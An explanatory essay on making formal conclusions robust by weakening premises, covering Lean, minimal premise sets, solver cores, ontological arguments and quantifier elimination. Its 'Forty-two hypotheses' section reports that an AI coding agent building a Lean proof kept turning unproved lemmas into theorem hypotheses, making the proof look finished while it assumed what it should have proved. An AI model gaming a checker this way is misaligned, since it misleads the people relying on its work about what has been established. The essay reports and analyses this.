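# Weakening premises and proving that formal conclusions are robust

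## What a checked proof leaves to be trusted

A formal proof uses fixed rules of logic to derive a conclusion from premises, which are statements the proof takes as given. Some fields call them assumptions or hypotheses. If a computer has checked each step, there is little reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises. But if a premise is false, the conclusion may be false too, and checking the proof will not reveal this. Logicians, statisticians, economists and philosophers of science have developed techniques for reducing how much the premises must be trusted. They drop premises that the proof never uses, look for less demanding ones that still suffice, replace exact values with ranges or probabilities, and prove one result for many models at once. Even with these techniques, people must always judge something for themselves.

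### Valid and sound

Suppose a town council wants to know whether to lower its speed limit. An adviser offers three premises (the numbers are invented):

1. The new limit will lower the average speed on the town's roads by 4 km/h.
2. Each km/h off the average speed prevents exactly 3 injuries a year.
3. The new limit is worthwhile if and only if it prevents at least 10 injuries a year.

Four times three is twelve, which is more than ten, so the limit is worthwhile. Write *s* for the fall in average speed, *b* for the injuries prevented each year and *W* for "the limit is worthwhile", and the whole argument fits on a line:

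$$s = 4,\quad b = 3s,\quad W \leftrightarrow b \ge 10 \;\;\vdash\;\; W$$

The sign ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left.

This argument is *valid*, which means there is no possible situation in which all three premises are true and the conclusion is false. An argument can be valid even if its premises are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are also true, and whether the council's argument is sound depends on facts about drivers and accidents. If drivers ignore the signs and slow down by only 1 km/h, the limit prevents 3 injuries, and the argument is still valid but not sound. An unsound argument can still have a true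 conclusion. The limit might prevent twenty injuries for some reason unrelated to the argument that the adviser never considered, and the council would then be right to adopt it.

### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is software in which people write statements and proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are the best known. In Lean the council's argument looks like this:

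```lean
import Mathlib

theorem limit_worthwhile (s b : ℝ) (W : Prop)
    (speed : s = 4) (injuries : b = 3 * s)
    (meaning : W ↔ 10 ≤ b) : W :=
  meaning.mpr (by linarith)
```

Everything from `theorem` up to `:=` is the *formal statement*, with the three premises in brackets and the conclusion `W` after the last colon. The final line is the proof. The word `linarith` calls a search program for linear arithmetic, and Lean compiles the result into a complete derivation. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, a small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, then checks this derivation. Nobody has to trust the search program, because the kernel would reject a faulty derivation.

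The kernel has no access to speed cameras. Change `s = 4` to `s = 400` and it accepts the theorem just as readily.

A proof can also depend on premises that the theorem doesn't state. Lean lets users declare axioms, which later proofs may use freely. In a small example from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), two axioms are that the cat is blue and that everything blue is nice, and the theorem to prove is that the cat is nice. Someone who read only the theorem would see no premises. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a proof depends on. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three standard axioms of Lean's logic are harmless, and any custom axiom on the list is a premise that the reader has to assess.

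The same page lists what must still be trusted after the strictest available procedure, which can run the proof through independently written checkers as well as Lean's own kernel. Lean's logic must be consistent, the checkers must not all share a bug, the tools around them must work, and the formal statement must mean what people take it to mean. The last condition is a real source of error because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it, the kernel checks proofs and not statements. The risk in the checking itself is small by comparison. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness in Isabelle, advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, and list those assumptions publicly in *What the Proofs Assume*.

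Formalizing a proof does not make its premises true, but it does require stating them explicitly. *EconCSLib* (Garg 2026) reports on 20 papers from economics and computation that language models translated into Lean. In one of them, a theorem's strict inequality turned out to hold only if certain success probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1, a condition the paper had left implicit.

Policy arguments have bigger gaps. In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) formalized in Isabelle part of a real debate on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the Earth's climate. One argument in that debate runs roughly as follows: institutions may prove unable to control risky technologies over long periods; if they are unable, a catastrophe is possible; so a catastrophe is possible. A model finder, a program that searches for situations in which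 the premises hold and the conclusion fails, found such a situation. The premises establish only that a catastrophe is *possibly possible*, so the argument also needs the principle that whatever is possibly possible is possible. Another argument, that climate engineering is wrong because nobody can predict its side effects, became valid only when Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the premise that interventions with unpredictable side effects are wrong. Because they chose to treat every argument as a deduction, everything fallible about an argument ends up in its premises.

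### Three kinds of premise

The council's three premises differ in what it would take to judge them.

Premise 1 is an *empirical claim*, so measurement can settle it. Software engineers have long dealt with such premises, because a program can be correct while the machinery around it misbehaves. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates what a program must do (the specification *S*) from the given facts about its surroundings (the environment *E*), and asks that the two together entail what the customer wants (the requirement *R*), so that *E, S ⊢ R*. In his example, a sensor in a lift switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, the program cuts the motor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches. It stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. But the 8 inches depends on the motor and cable. If wear lets the car coast for 9 inches, it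 stops three quarters of an inch too high, even though the derivation is still valid.

Premise 2 is a *modelling idealization*. Nobody believes that each km/h prevents exactly three injuries, on every road and at every speed. Panjwani and Lehtinen (2023), in *Soundness Analysis*, distinguish idealizations, which distort some property of what they describe, from abstractions, which leave properties out. A model of road injuries abstracts if it leaves out the weather, and idealizes if it draws a perfectly straight line from speed to injuries. An abstract description can still be true, but an idealization is false as stated, so any argument that relies on one is unsound before anybody has collected data. Defenders of the argument have to show that its conclusion would also follow from something true.

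Probability models often belong in this class. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, point out that observations, however many, do not entail a general theory. Deducing the theory from them requires an added premise, such as a probability model. Even if ten balls drawn from a box of 50 are all black, a formal proof about the colour of the next ball needs a premise about the kind of distribution that the box came from.

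Premise 3 defines "worthwhile" in terms of *b*, but *b* still needs a meaning. Jackson calls the terms at the bottom of such a chain of definitions ground terms. Each needs a *designation*, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following Zave and Jackson, describes as an informal account of what a basic formal term refers to in the world. For example, *b* could count the injuries that police record or those that hospitals treat, and the truth of premise 2 may well depend on which. Jackson advises choosing as ground terms only things that people can recognise reliably, and he warns that familiar nouns often fail this test. "Flight" seems a natural basic term for an airline's software, but it is unclear whether it includes cancelled flights.

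A definition cannot be false in the way a measurement can, but it can include a decision that should be argued for separately. The threshold of ten injuries is a value judgment about how much a slower town is worth, which measurement cannot settle. Measurement also cannot settle whether unpredictable interventions are wrong, but the climate-engineering argument states that moral claim openly as a premise, which is arguably better than building it into a definition.

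### Why weaker premises make stronger theorems

Premise *A* is *weaker* than premise *B* if *B* implies *A* but *A* does not imply *B*. "The average speed falls by at least 3.5 km/h" is weaker than "the average speed falls by 4 km/h". In Panjwani and Lehtinen's example from economics, "demand falls as price rises" is weaker than the equation *D* = 1/*p*, where *D* is demand and *p* is price. The equation implies that demand falls as price rises, but so do many other equations.

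Now suppose that someone proves *C* from the weaker premise *A*. Since *B* implies *A*, the theorem "if *B* then *C*" follows. The reverse does not hold in general, because a proof from *B* does not establish *C* in situations where *A* is true and *B* is false. The theorem with the weaker premise is stronger in the sense that it implies the other theorem and applies to more situations. It is also safer to rely on, because *A* is true whenever *B* is true and is therefore at least as probable as *B*.

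The gain can be large. The economists Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz built a model of Russia after the Soviet collapse to explain why privatization did not create much demand for the rule of law. Their model has a continuum of owners, each with an asset-stripping ability between 0 and 1, and a differentiable function for the probability that the rule of law will arrive. They used calculus to derive a multiplier effect, in which a small change in support for the rule of law reinforces itself. Panjwani and Lehtinen derived the same effect from three premises that specify only the direction of each effect. The larger the group that favours the status quo, the less likely the rule of law becomes. The likelier the rule of law, the better at asset-stripping an owner must be to keep favouring the status quo. The higher the ability required, the smaller the group. A rise in the probability therefore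 shrinks the group, which raises the probability again. As Panjwani and Lehtinen say, it is still an open empirical question whether these premises were true of Russia in the 1990s. But a historian could at least investigate them, whereas we already know that Russia did not have a continuum of owners.

The speed-limit argument can illustrate the five main ways to weaken what a proof assumes. If the adviser had also assumed that traffic volume stays constant, the council could delete that premise, since the derivation never uses it. It could replace "exactly 3 injuries" with the weaker "at least 3 injuries". It could replace the value 4 km/h with a range, say 3.5 to 5. It could bound the conclusion's probability. If premise 1 has a 90% chance of being true and premise 2 an 80% chance, both are true with a probability of at least 70%, however the two are related. Finally, it could drop the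 straight line and prove the result for a whole *model family*, such as every curve on which a larger fall in speed never prevents fewer injuries and a fall of 3.5 km/h prevents at least ten. Weakening has a limit, because a premise that entails the conclusion cannot be weaker than the conclusion.

### Robust conclusions, breakdown points and residual premises

A *robust conclusion* holds for every member of a stated range or model family, so the term means little unless the range or family is named. Under the rule *b* = 3*s*, if the fall in speed is anywhere from 3.5 to 5 km/h, the limit prevents between 10.5 and 15 injuries, and the conclusion that it is worthwhile is robust over that range. If the range starts at 3 km/h instead, the conclusion is no longer robust, because a fall of 3 km/h prevents only 9 injuries, too few for the limit to be worthwhile.

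The *breakdown point* is the smallest departure from an assumption at which the conclusion stops following. With *b* = 3*s*, the limit prevents ten injuries when *s* is 10/3, or about 3.33 km/h. The adviser assumed 4 km/h, so the breakdown point is a shortfall of two thirds of a km/h, and any larger shortfall defeats the argument. The council can now ask whether the fall in speed could be more than a sixth below the forecast, which is easier to answer than whether it will be exactly 4 km/h.

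Breakdown points need some care when several premises are uncertain at once. With *s* held at 4, the number of injuries prevented per km/h can drop from 3 to 2.5 before the conclusion fails. But if the true values are 3.6 km/h and 2.7 injuries per km/h, the product is 9.72, below the required 10, so the speed limit is not worthwhile even though neither premise has reached its breakdown point.

*Residual premises* are the premises a proof still needs after all the weakening is done. The council's might be that the average speed falls by at least 3.5 km/h, that each km/h prevents at least 3 injuries, and that "worthwhile" and "injury" mean what the council has agreed they mean.

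seL4's developers, for example, publish a list of the assumptions behind their proof. They assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers argue that an explicit list like this reduces what must be trusted from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific items. They acknowledge that, in the part of the proof that deals with virtual memory, readers have to trust them to have identified every necessary condition. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, which the developers know to be false. That proof therefore doesn't rule out leaks through channels missing from the model, such as timing.

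Medvedev and colleagues offer a first measurement of how short such lists can be. They had two AI agents solve four small scientific problems, such as how fast a cup of coffee cools, and prove the answers in Lean from assumptions that a human scientist reviewed. The proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines, and the scientist had to read between 16 and 97 of them, or 6% to 23% of each proof. These were toy problems, and a line count shows how much the scientist had to read but not how hard it was to judge. In seven of the eight runs, the scientist needed more than one round of review.

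Any technique for weakening premises has to be judged both by how few claims it leaves for people to assess and by whether people can check those claims. Even a long list of remaining premises may be harmless if each takes a minute to confirm, whereas a short one is of little use if nobody can find out whether the premises are true.

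## Removing premises the proof does not need

If the council's adviser adds a fourth premise, that traffic volume stays constant, readers can easily see that the argument doesn't need it. When an argument has dozens of premises, or a program found the proof, identifying the unnecessary premises takes a systematic search.

### Deleting premises one at a time

The simplest search needs only a prover, a program that looks for a derivation of a conclusion from given premises.

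1. Take one premise off the list and run the prover on the rest.
2. If the prover still reaches the conclusion, discard the premise for good. Otherwise put it back.
3. Go on to the next premise, always working from the list as it now stands, until every premise has had its turn.

The proof still works without the council's premise that traffic volume is constant, but it needs the other three. Without *s* = 4, for example, the fall in speed could be 1 km/h. These three premises form a *minimal premise set*, which means that together they entail the conclusion and no smaller selection of them does.

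It may seem that one pass is not enough, because later deletions could make an earlier premise superfluous. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, prove that this cannot happen. Their proof relies on the fact that extra premises never destroy an entailment. Let *R* be the final list, and suppose that a smaller part of it, *M*, already entails the conclusion *C*. Pick a premise *x* that is in *R* but not in *M*. When the procedure tested *x*, the list *S* at that moment still contained all of *M*, so

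$$M \vdash C \quad\text{and}\quad M \subseteq S \setminus \{x\}, \quad\text{hence}\quad S \setminus \{x\} \vdash C$$

The prover would therefore have reached *C* without *x*, and the procedure would have discarded *x*. But *x* is in *R*, so there is no such *M*.

This proof assumes a prover that always answers correctly. In first-order logic and richer logics, no program can always tell whether a conclusion follows. A real prover sometimes fails to find a derivation that exists, and the procedure then keeps a premise it could have dropped. A counterexample proves that a premise is needed. The fall of only 1 km/h, for example, proves that the argument needs a premise about speed.

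Deleting a premise makes an argument safer only if the remaining premises don't already imply it. Traffic volume could change while the adviser's other assumptions stayed true, so the argument covers more situations without the premise about traffic volume. Suppose the adviser had also listed "the limit will prevent at least 9 injuries a year". The proof doesn't need this premise either, because the others imply it. Deleting it saves the reader some time, but anyone who accepts the remaining premises is still committed to it.

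### Unsatisfiable cores

One-at-a-time deletion runs the prover once for every premise. SAT and SMT solvers can often do most of the work in a single run. A SAT solver takes formulas built from true-or-false variables and looks for an assignment that makes them all true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain things like arithmetic. To find out whether some premises entail *C*, the user gives the solver the premises together with the negation of *C*:

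$$p_1,\dots,p_n \vdash C \iff \{p_1,\dots,p_n,\neg C\}\ \text{is unsatisfiable}$$

An *unsatisfiable core* is a subset of these formulas that is unsatisfiable by itself. The user attaches a switch to each formula, and the solver reports a set of switches that produce a contradiction when on together. The premises that remain after removing ¬*C* from the core are enough to imply *C*. Solvers often return a larger core than necessary, but further calls can shrink it.

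If ¬*C* is not in the core, the premises contradict one another and would prove any other conclusion just as well.

Ghassabani and colleagues extended the idea to systems that run step by step, such as the software in aircraft and medical devices. A program called a model checker proves that a condition holds in every state the system can reach, usually by induction, showing that the condition holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The premises are the equations that describe a step, and a subset of them that still suffices for the proof is called an *inductive validity core*. In their example, a filter combines its input with its previous output by some function *f*, takes the absolute value, and adds it to a running total. The total is never negative, whatever *f* does, so the minimal core leaves out the equation for *f*, which a tool that only traced which variables feed into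 which would have kept.

They tested both methods on 476 models. One-at-a-time deletion exceeded a one-hour limit on 19 of them. The method based on unsatisfiable cores took 0.2 seconds on average with the solver Z3, adding about 17% to the time for the proof itself, but its cores were on average 21% larger than minimal ones. One reason is that proofs by induction usually need auxiliary lemmas, and the method considers only the lemmas in the proof it starts from. No algorithm can always find a minimal core, because deciding whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking, which is undecidable for many systems.

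A core can also reveal problems with the premises. Engineers sometimes describe a system's surroundings so restrictively that the proof succeeds but the system fails in use, and they can notice such a description when it appears in the core. A surprisingly small core may mean that the condition being proved is weaker than its author thought.

### One conclusion, two minimal sets

The three premises *c* ∧ *d*, *b* and *b* → *c* together entail *c*. Here *b* means that the river is above three metres, *c* that the bridge is closed, and *d* that the ferry isn't running.

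If the procedure tests *c* ∧ *d* first, it discards it, because *b* and *b* → *c* still give *c*. Both of those must then stay. If it tests *b* first, it discards *b*, then *b* → *c*, and keeps *c* ∧ *d*. So the two minimal sets are

$$\{\,c \wedge d\,\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \{\,b,\; b \to c\,\}$$

and which one comes out depends only on the order of testing.

The first set has fewer premises than the second, but it isn't weaker, because either set can be true without the other. The first is true when the bridge is closed and the ferry isn't running, while the second is true when the river is high and the bridge is closed. Having fewer premises doesn't make the first set more credible either. Suppose a river gauge makes *b* 95% likely, and a strictly enforced rule makes *b* → *c* 99% likely. Then the second set is at least 94% likely to be true. If the ferry has only a 60% chance of being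 out of service, the first set, *c* ∧ *d*, can't be more than 60% likely.

The number of premises also depends on how people write them down. Joining *b* and *b* → *c* with "and" turns two premises into one. Deletion treats *c* ∧ *d* as a single premise, so it cannot remove *d* alone, even though the proof does not need it. Ghassabani and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since it keeps or drops whole equations. Splitting *c* ∧ *d* into two premises would let deletion remove *d*, the claim about the ferry, but would leave *c*, which restates the conclusion.

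Finding every minimal set of premises is more informative than finding one, though the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of premises. A premise that belongs to every minimal set is indispensable. In this example no premise does, so a reader who distrusts the news about the ferry can still reach the conclusion from the gauge and the rule.

### What Lean's tools look for

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem's proof depends on, so the theorem doesn't need any declared axiom missing from that list. But the list doesn't include the hypotheses in the theorem's own statement.

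Linters, programs that scan code for likely mistakes, can detect some unneeded premises. In *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020) describe the linters of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. One flags any hypothesis that appears nowhere in the rest of the statement or in the proof, which they say is a very common beginner's mistake. Another catches one kind of overly strong hypothesis, where a theorem asks for a specific element of a collection but only needs the collection to be nonempty. Mathlib runs the linters on every proposed change, and authors can mark exceptions.

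Hypotheses about algebraic structure are harder to check because Lean bundles them into *type classes*. The class of ordered commutative groups, for example, combines the laws of a group, the law *ab* = *ba* and a compatible ordering. A proof that uses everything except the ordering has no unused hypothesis, but it still assumes too much. *Automatically Generalizing Theorems Using Typeclasses* (Best, 2022) presents a program that finds such cases. It collects the classes required by the lemmas in a finished proof, then searches the hierarchy of classes for the weakest assumptions that supply them all. One theorem in the paper states that (*ab*)⁻¹ = *a*⁻¹*b*⁻¹ in any ordered commutative group. The lemmas in its proof require a group and commutative multiplication, so a commutative group is enough.

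Best ran the program once over mathlib, which then had about 80,000 declarations, and got 2,877 suggestions. Some were wrong or not useful. Others were substantial, such as generalizing theorems from fields, where one can divide by anything except zero, to commutative rings, where division may be impossible.

People can also look for the weakest assumptions as they write a proof. In *Designing a general library for convolutions*, van Doorn (2022) proved each property of convolution from the minimal assumptions it needs. Convolution is an operation that combines two functions, and image software uses it to blur pictures. Its definition requires little more than that the inputs can be subtracted, whereas the results about smoothness require much more.

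Best's program was for Lean 3. When Paz (2024), in *Generalize instances*, asked whether Lean had such a tool, Kim Morrison answered that nobody had finished it or moved it to Lean 4. Replacements have since appeared. Gerbscheid (2025), in *Linter for generalizing type class hypotheses*, posted a simple one that checks whether a proof uses a class only through one particular part of it. The *AutoGeneralization* package on Reservoir proposes weaker classes, has Lean's kernel check the result, and can repeat this until the statement stops changing.

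The pruning tool in AXLE, a free online service from the company Axiom Math, removes proof commands that do nothing and intermediate claims that the proof never refers to (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, *AXLE*, 2026). It repeats this until it finds nothing more to remove, and undoes any change that breaks the proof. None of the three operations listed in its documentation, Axiom Math's *simplify_theorems*, deletes a hypothesis of the theorem itself. But if the only step that mentions a hypothesis is an unused intermediate claim, a linter can flag the hypothesis once pruning removes that claim.

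Linters and Best's program examine an existing proof, so they cannot show whether a different proof would need fewer or weaker premises. Deleting premises and running a prover can find a different proof. Best thought that even re-running the same proofs with weaker classes would be far too slow for a library the size of mathlib, though he noted that researchers had used similar techniques in Mizar, an older proof assistant.

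### Anselm's argument from a single premise

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, as that than which nothing greater can be conceived, must exist in reality. Call such a thing *unsurpassable*. In 1991 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta put the argument into formal logic with three premises:

- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- There is an unsurpassable thing, meaning a conceivable thing such that nothing conceivable is greater.
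- If *the* unsurpassable thing does not exist in reality, then something conceivable is greater than it.

In their logic, "there is" doesn't imply existence in reality, so the second premise does not simply assert that God exists. The first two premises guarantee exactly one unsurpassable thing. If it didn't exist in reality, the third premise would imply that something is greater than it, which is a contradiction.

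Oppenheimer and Zalta then gave the argument to a prover called Prover9, which derived God's existence from the third premise alone. They reported this result in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011).

One premise can be enough because of how their logic treats the word "the". The logic follows Bertrand Russell, so a simple statement about "the so-and-so" is true only if there is exactly one so-and-so. Suppose the unsurpassable thing does not exist in reality. By the third premise, something is greater than it. That is a simple statement about the unsurpassable thing, so there must be exactly one such thing. But then nothing conceivable is greater than it, which is a contradiction, so it exists in reality.

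Anyone who accepts the third premise has therefore accepted the second as well. In fact, the third premise is true exactly when the conclusion is. The proof just given derives the conclusion from the premise. Conversely, if the unsurpassable thing exists, the premise's "if" clause is false, which makes the whole premise true. So someone who doubts that God exists has just as much reason to doubt the premise. According to Vestrucci's *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence* (2022), Oppenheimer and Zalta conceded that without independent support for the premise, the simplified argument fails to show that God exists.

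The philosopher Paweł Garbacz replied in 2012 in *PROVER9's Simplification Explained Away*. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017) accept that they made mistakes in translating their argument for the prover, and credit Garbacz with noticing some of them. Prover9 has no notation for "the so-and-so", and they had used one formula for two different claims. With a better translation, Prover9 needs all three premises. They maintain that the one-premise argument above is valid, but it isn't the proof Prover9 found.

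In 2021 they also reworded the third premise. According to Vestrucci, the new version is that for anything unsurpassable that does not exist in reality, something conceivable is greater. This is automatically true if nothing is unsurpassable, so it no longer implies the second premise, and the argument needs all three premises again. The change is arguably an improvement, because a doubter can now consider the premises separately, without first deciding whether God exists.

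### Gödel's logic and Gödel's axioms

In his 1970 ontological argument, Kurt Gödel defined a God-like being as one that has every "positive" property, and argued that such a being necessarily exists. Reasoning about necessity requires a modal logic, and modal logics differ in the principles they contain. The basic one is K. KB adds the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible. S5, the usual choice for Gödel's argument, is stronger than KB. It includes the principle that whatever is possibly possible is possible, which the climate-engineering argument also needed.

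Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo studied the argument with automated provers and found that KB is enough, as *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists* (2020) recounts. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) reaches the same result for a version of Gödel's argument with a corrected definition. Philosophers who ran the argument in S5 therefore assumed more than they needed through their choice of logic, where few readers would look for a premise. A critic who rejects the principle about possible possibility cannot object to the argument on that ground.

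*Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) also describes how one of the provers, Leo-II, detected that Gödel's original axioms are inconsistent, even in K. The inconsistency comes from his definition of an *essence* of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. Under this definition, a property that nothing could have, such as being different from itself, is an essence of everything, because anything that had it would trivially have every other property too. Gödel then defined a thing as necessarily existing if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence, and he counted necessary existence as a positive property. His axioms imply that every positive property could belong to something. But if anything had necessary existence, something would have to be different from itself. Dana Scott's 1972 version avoids this by requiring that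 a thing actually have its essence, and apparently nobody noticed that he had removed a contradiction.

Gödel's original axioms are inconsistent, and inconsistent premises entail everything, so they prove both that God exists and that God does not. Minimizing them could have produced a short list that looked impressive but was still inconsistent. A sensible first step, before removing any premises, is therefore to look for a situation in which all of them are true. Oppenheimer and Zalta used the model finder Mace4 to do this for Anselm's argument.

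In *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022), Benzmüller changed some of Gödel's premises as well as dropping others, so someone who accepts Gödel's premises need not accept Benzmüller's. The new argument is valid even in the modal logic K and doesn't use the notions of essence or necessary existence. It also avoids *modal collapse*, the unwelcome consequence of Gödel's argument that everything true is necessarily true.

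### Forty-two hypotheses

A proof can use premises it does not need. Ilin (2026), *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, describes a project in which this happened repeatedly. The project formalized a proof that in a plasma (a gas of charged particles) in a steady state, the particles' velocities follow the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere, the electric field is zero and the magnetic field is constant. One AI system, Gemini DeepThink, came up with the proof, and another, Claude Code, wrote the Lean version in ten days. Ilin supervised and wrote no code.

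When Claude Code reached a lemma that was hard to prove, it tended to add the lemma to the theorem's hypotheses instead of proving it. By 4 March 2026 there were 42 such hypotheses. Lean accepted the code. A linter for unused hypotheses would not have flagged these hypotheses, because the proof used them, and the same proof would have failed if one were deleted. Only a prover capable of proving the missing lemma could have shown that the hypothesis was unnecessary.

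On 2 March, Ilin complained to Claude Code that it kept "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven". He made it a rule to leave a gap in the proof rather than add a hypothesis. Lean programmers mark such a gap with the word `sorry`, which triggers a warning, whereas an extra hypothesis looks like any other part of the theorem. From 7 March, he had the AI review its own work as a hostile referee, which exposed some false hypotheses as well as unnecessary ones.

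The number of hypotheses fell from 42 to 12 in the final theorem, but some of the steps achieved less than that drop suggests. Claude Code bundled fifteen hypotheses about how the distribution behaves at high velocities into a single one called `VelocityDecayConditions`, which lowered the count by fourteen without weakening anything. The real reduction came on 8 and 9 March, when the AI tools proved that all 17 conditions then in the bundle hold for particles that interact through electrical forces. This proof took about 4,000 lines of Lean, and Ilin calls it the hardest part of the project.

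Other hypotheses became consequences of the ones that remained. The continuity of the particle density, for example, now follows from bounds on the distribution. So does a limit on how fast the logarithm of the distribution *f* can grow. The proof derives it from the smoothness of *f* and from the hypothesis that, for some constants *C* and *K* and each component *vᵢ* of the velocity *v*,

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\right| \le C\,(1+\lVert v\rVert)^K f$$

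This inequality remains a premise. Ilin points out that it does not follow from the assumption that *f* falls off rapidly at high velocities, but argues that it is physically reasonable. The other eleven hypotheses are the rapid fall-off, the four equations that define a steady state, three smoothness conditions, and the requirements that *f* and two physical constants be positive.

Even then, one kind of hypothesis was too strong. After Ilin announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, a mathlib maintainer, noticed that the code required functions to be *analytic*, which is much stricter than the infinite differentiability Ilin had intended. The corrected theorem assumes less than either, requiring only three continuous derivatives in velocity and two in space. Gouëzel and other reviewers also suggested proving that something satisfies all 12 hypotheses at once. The expected equilibrium does,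 so the hypotheses are consistent, unlike Gödel's original axioms.

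## Computing the weakest assumption that suffices

Deleting premises helps when an argument has more than it needs. If it has too few, someone has to add one, and a guess that makes the conclusion follow may assume far more than necessary. When the premises are about numbers, a computer can often find the exact weakest premise that suffices.

### Eliminating quantifiers

A *quantifier* is a phrase such as "there is an *x*" (written ∃*x*) or "for all *x*" (∀*x*). *Quantifier elimination* turns a formula that contains quantifiers into an equivalent one that doesn't. Mulligan (2016), in *Automated Economic Reasoning with Quantifier Elimination*, introduces it with a fact from school algebra:

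$$\exists x\,(x^2 + px + r = 0) \iff p^2 \ge 4r$$

Nobody could check the left side by trying every number *x*, but checking the right side takes one calculation.

To find a missing premise, let *A* be the assumptions an argument already has and *H* its conclusion. Divide the variables into those the new premise may mention, *v*₁, and all the others, *v*₂. Then eliminate the quantifier from

$$\{\,v_1 : \forall v_2,\; A(v_1,v_2) \Rightarrow H(v_1,v_2)\,\}$$

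This is the set of values of *v*₁ for which the conclusion follows whatever values the other variables take. In the council's argument, drop the forecast of 4 km/h, keep *b* = 3*s*, and ask which falls in speed *s* would prevent at least ten injuries:

$$\{\,s : \forall b,\; b = 3s \Rightarrow b \ge 10\,\} = \{\,s : s \ge 10/3\,\}$$

The answer is the breakdown point, about 3.33 km/h. If the number of injuries prevented per km/h is also uncertain, it can be treated as a second variable, *k*. The condition then becomes *ks* ≥ 10, which also covers the case where both numbers are slightly lower than assumed.

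The computed condition is the *weakest sufficient condition* on *v*₁. It entails *H* when added to *A*, and every other condition on *v*₁ that does so implies it. To see why, let *K* be any sufficient condition. If a value of *v*₁ satisfies *K*, then for every *v*₂, *H* is true whenever *A* is, so the value also satisfies the computed condition.

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1930 that elimination is always possible for formulas built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, but his procedure was too slow to use. In 1973 George Collins introduced a faster one, *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, which cuts the space of possible values into finitely many cells. No polynomial in the formula changes sign inside a cell, so the formula is true throughout the cell or false throughout, and testing one point per cell is enough. In an example with a circle and a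 hyperbola, Mulligan needs to test at most 21 points in the whole plane.

Tarski's theorem does not cover exponentials or sines, but it can still apply to many economic claims because they depend on a function only through its value and slope at a point, which are numbers. A statement about all values of a slope covers every curve with such a slope, so nobody has to assume that supply or demand follows a particular formula.

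### Four verdicts

The same tools can test whether an argument needs another premise at all. Mulligan, Bradford and colleagues (2018), in *Non-linear Real Arithmetic Benchmarks derived from Automated Reasoning in Economics*, do this with two searches, one for an example in which *A* and *H* are both true and one for a counterexample in which *A* is true and *H* is false. There are four possible results, shown here for the council's rule *b* = 3*s* and the conclusion *b* ≥ 10:

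| Added to *b* = 3*s* | Example? | Counterexample? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 4 | yes | no | true |
| *s* ≥ 3 | yes (*s* = 4) | yes (*s* = 3) | mixed |
| *s* ≤ 3 | no | yes | false |
| *s* = 4 and *b* = 15 | no | no | contradictory assumptions |

In ordinary logic, the last case counts as true, but an economist needs to be told about it separately, as readers of Gödel's original axioms did. A mixed verdict means the argument needs another premise, which quantifier elimination can compute.

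*TheoryGuru* (Mulligan, Davenport and England, 2018) describes a package that runs these checks in Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, for economists who have never heard of quantifier elimination. The package first looks for typing errors and for contradictions among the assumptions. If the assumptions allow the conclusion to be either true or false, it can show a counterexample or suggest extra assumptions.

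### Taxes, recession and wages

According to *Quantifier Elimination for Reasoning in Economics* (Mulligan, Bradford and colleagues, 2018), the economist Paul Krugman claimed in a 2012 blog post that wages rise when taxes on labour supply are the main cause of a recession. The reasoning is natural enough: if taxes discourage people from working, labour becomes scarce and employers have to pay more for it.

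Their formal version has twelve variables, but the problem is small enough to solve by hand. From here on, *s* and *b* are slopes. When the wage *w* rises by one unit, workers supply *s* more units of labour and employers demand *b* fewer, where *s* and *b* are both positive. Let *dt* be the change in labour supply that taxes cause at a given wage, and *da* the change in labour demand at a given wage that comes from everything else. The change in employment, *dq*, must be the same on both sides of the market:

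$$dq = dt + s\,dw = da - b\,dw$$

Solving these equations gives

$$dw = \frac{da - dt}{s+b}, \qquad dq = \frac{s\,da + b\,dt}{s+b}$$

Wages therefore rise exactly when *da* > *dt*. With no change in demand, employment would have changed by *b dt*/(*s* + *b*). Mulligan and colleagues take "taxes are mainly responsible" to mean that this change is more than half of the actual fall in employment:

$$\frac{b\,dt}{s+b} \;<\; \frac12\cdot\frac{s\,da + b\,dt}{s+b} \;<\; 0$$

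The first inequality simplifies to *b dt* < *s da*, and the two together force *dt* to be negative.

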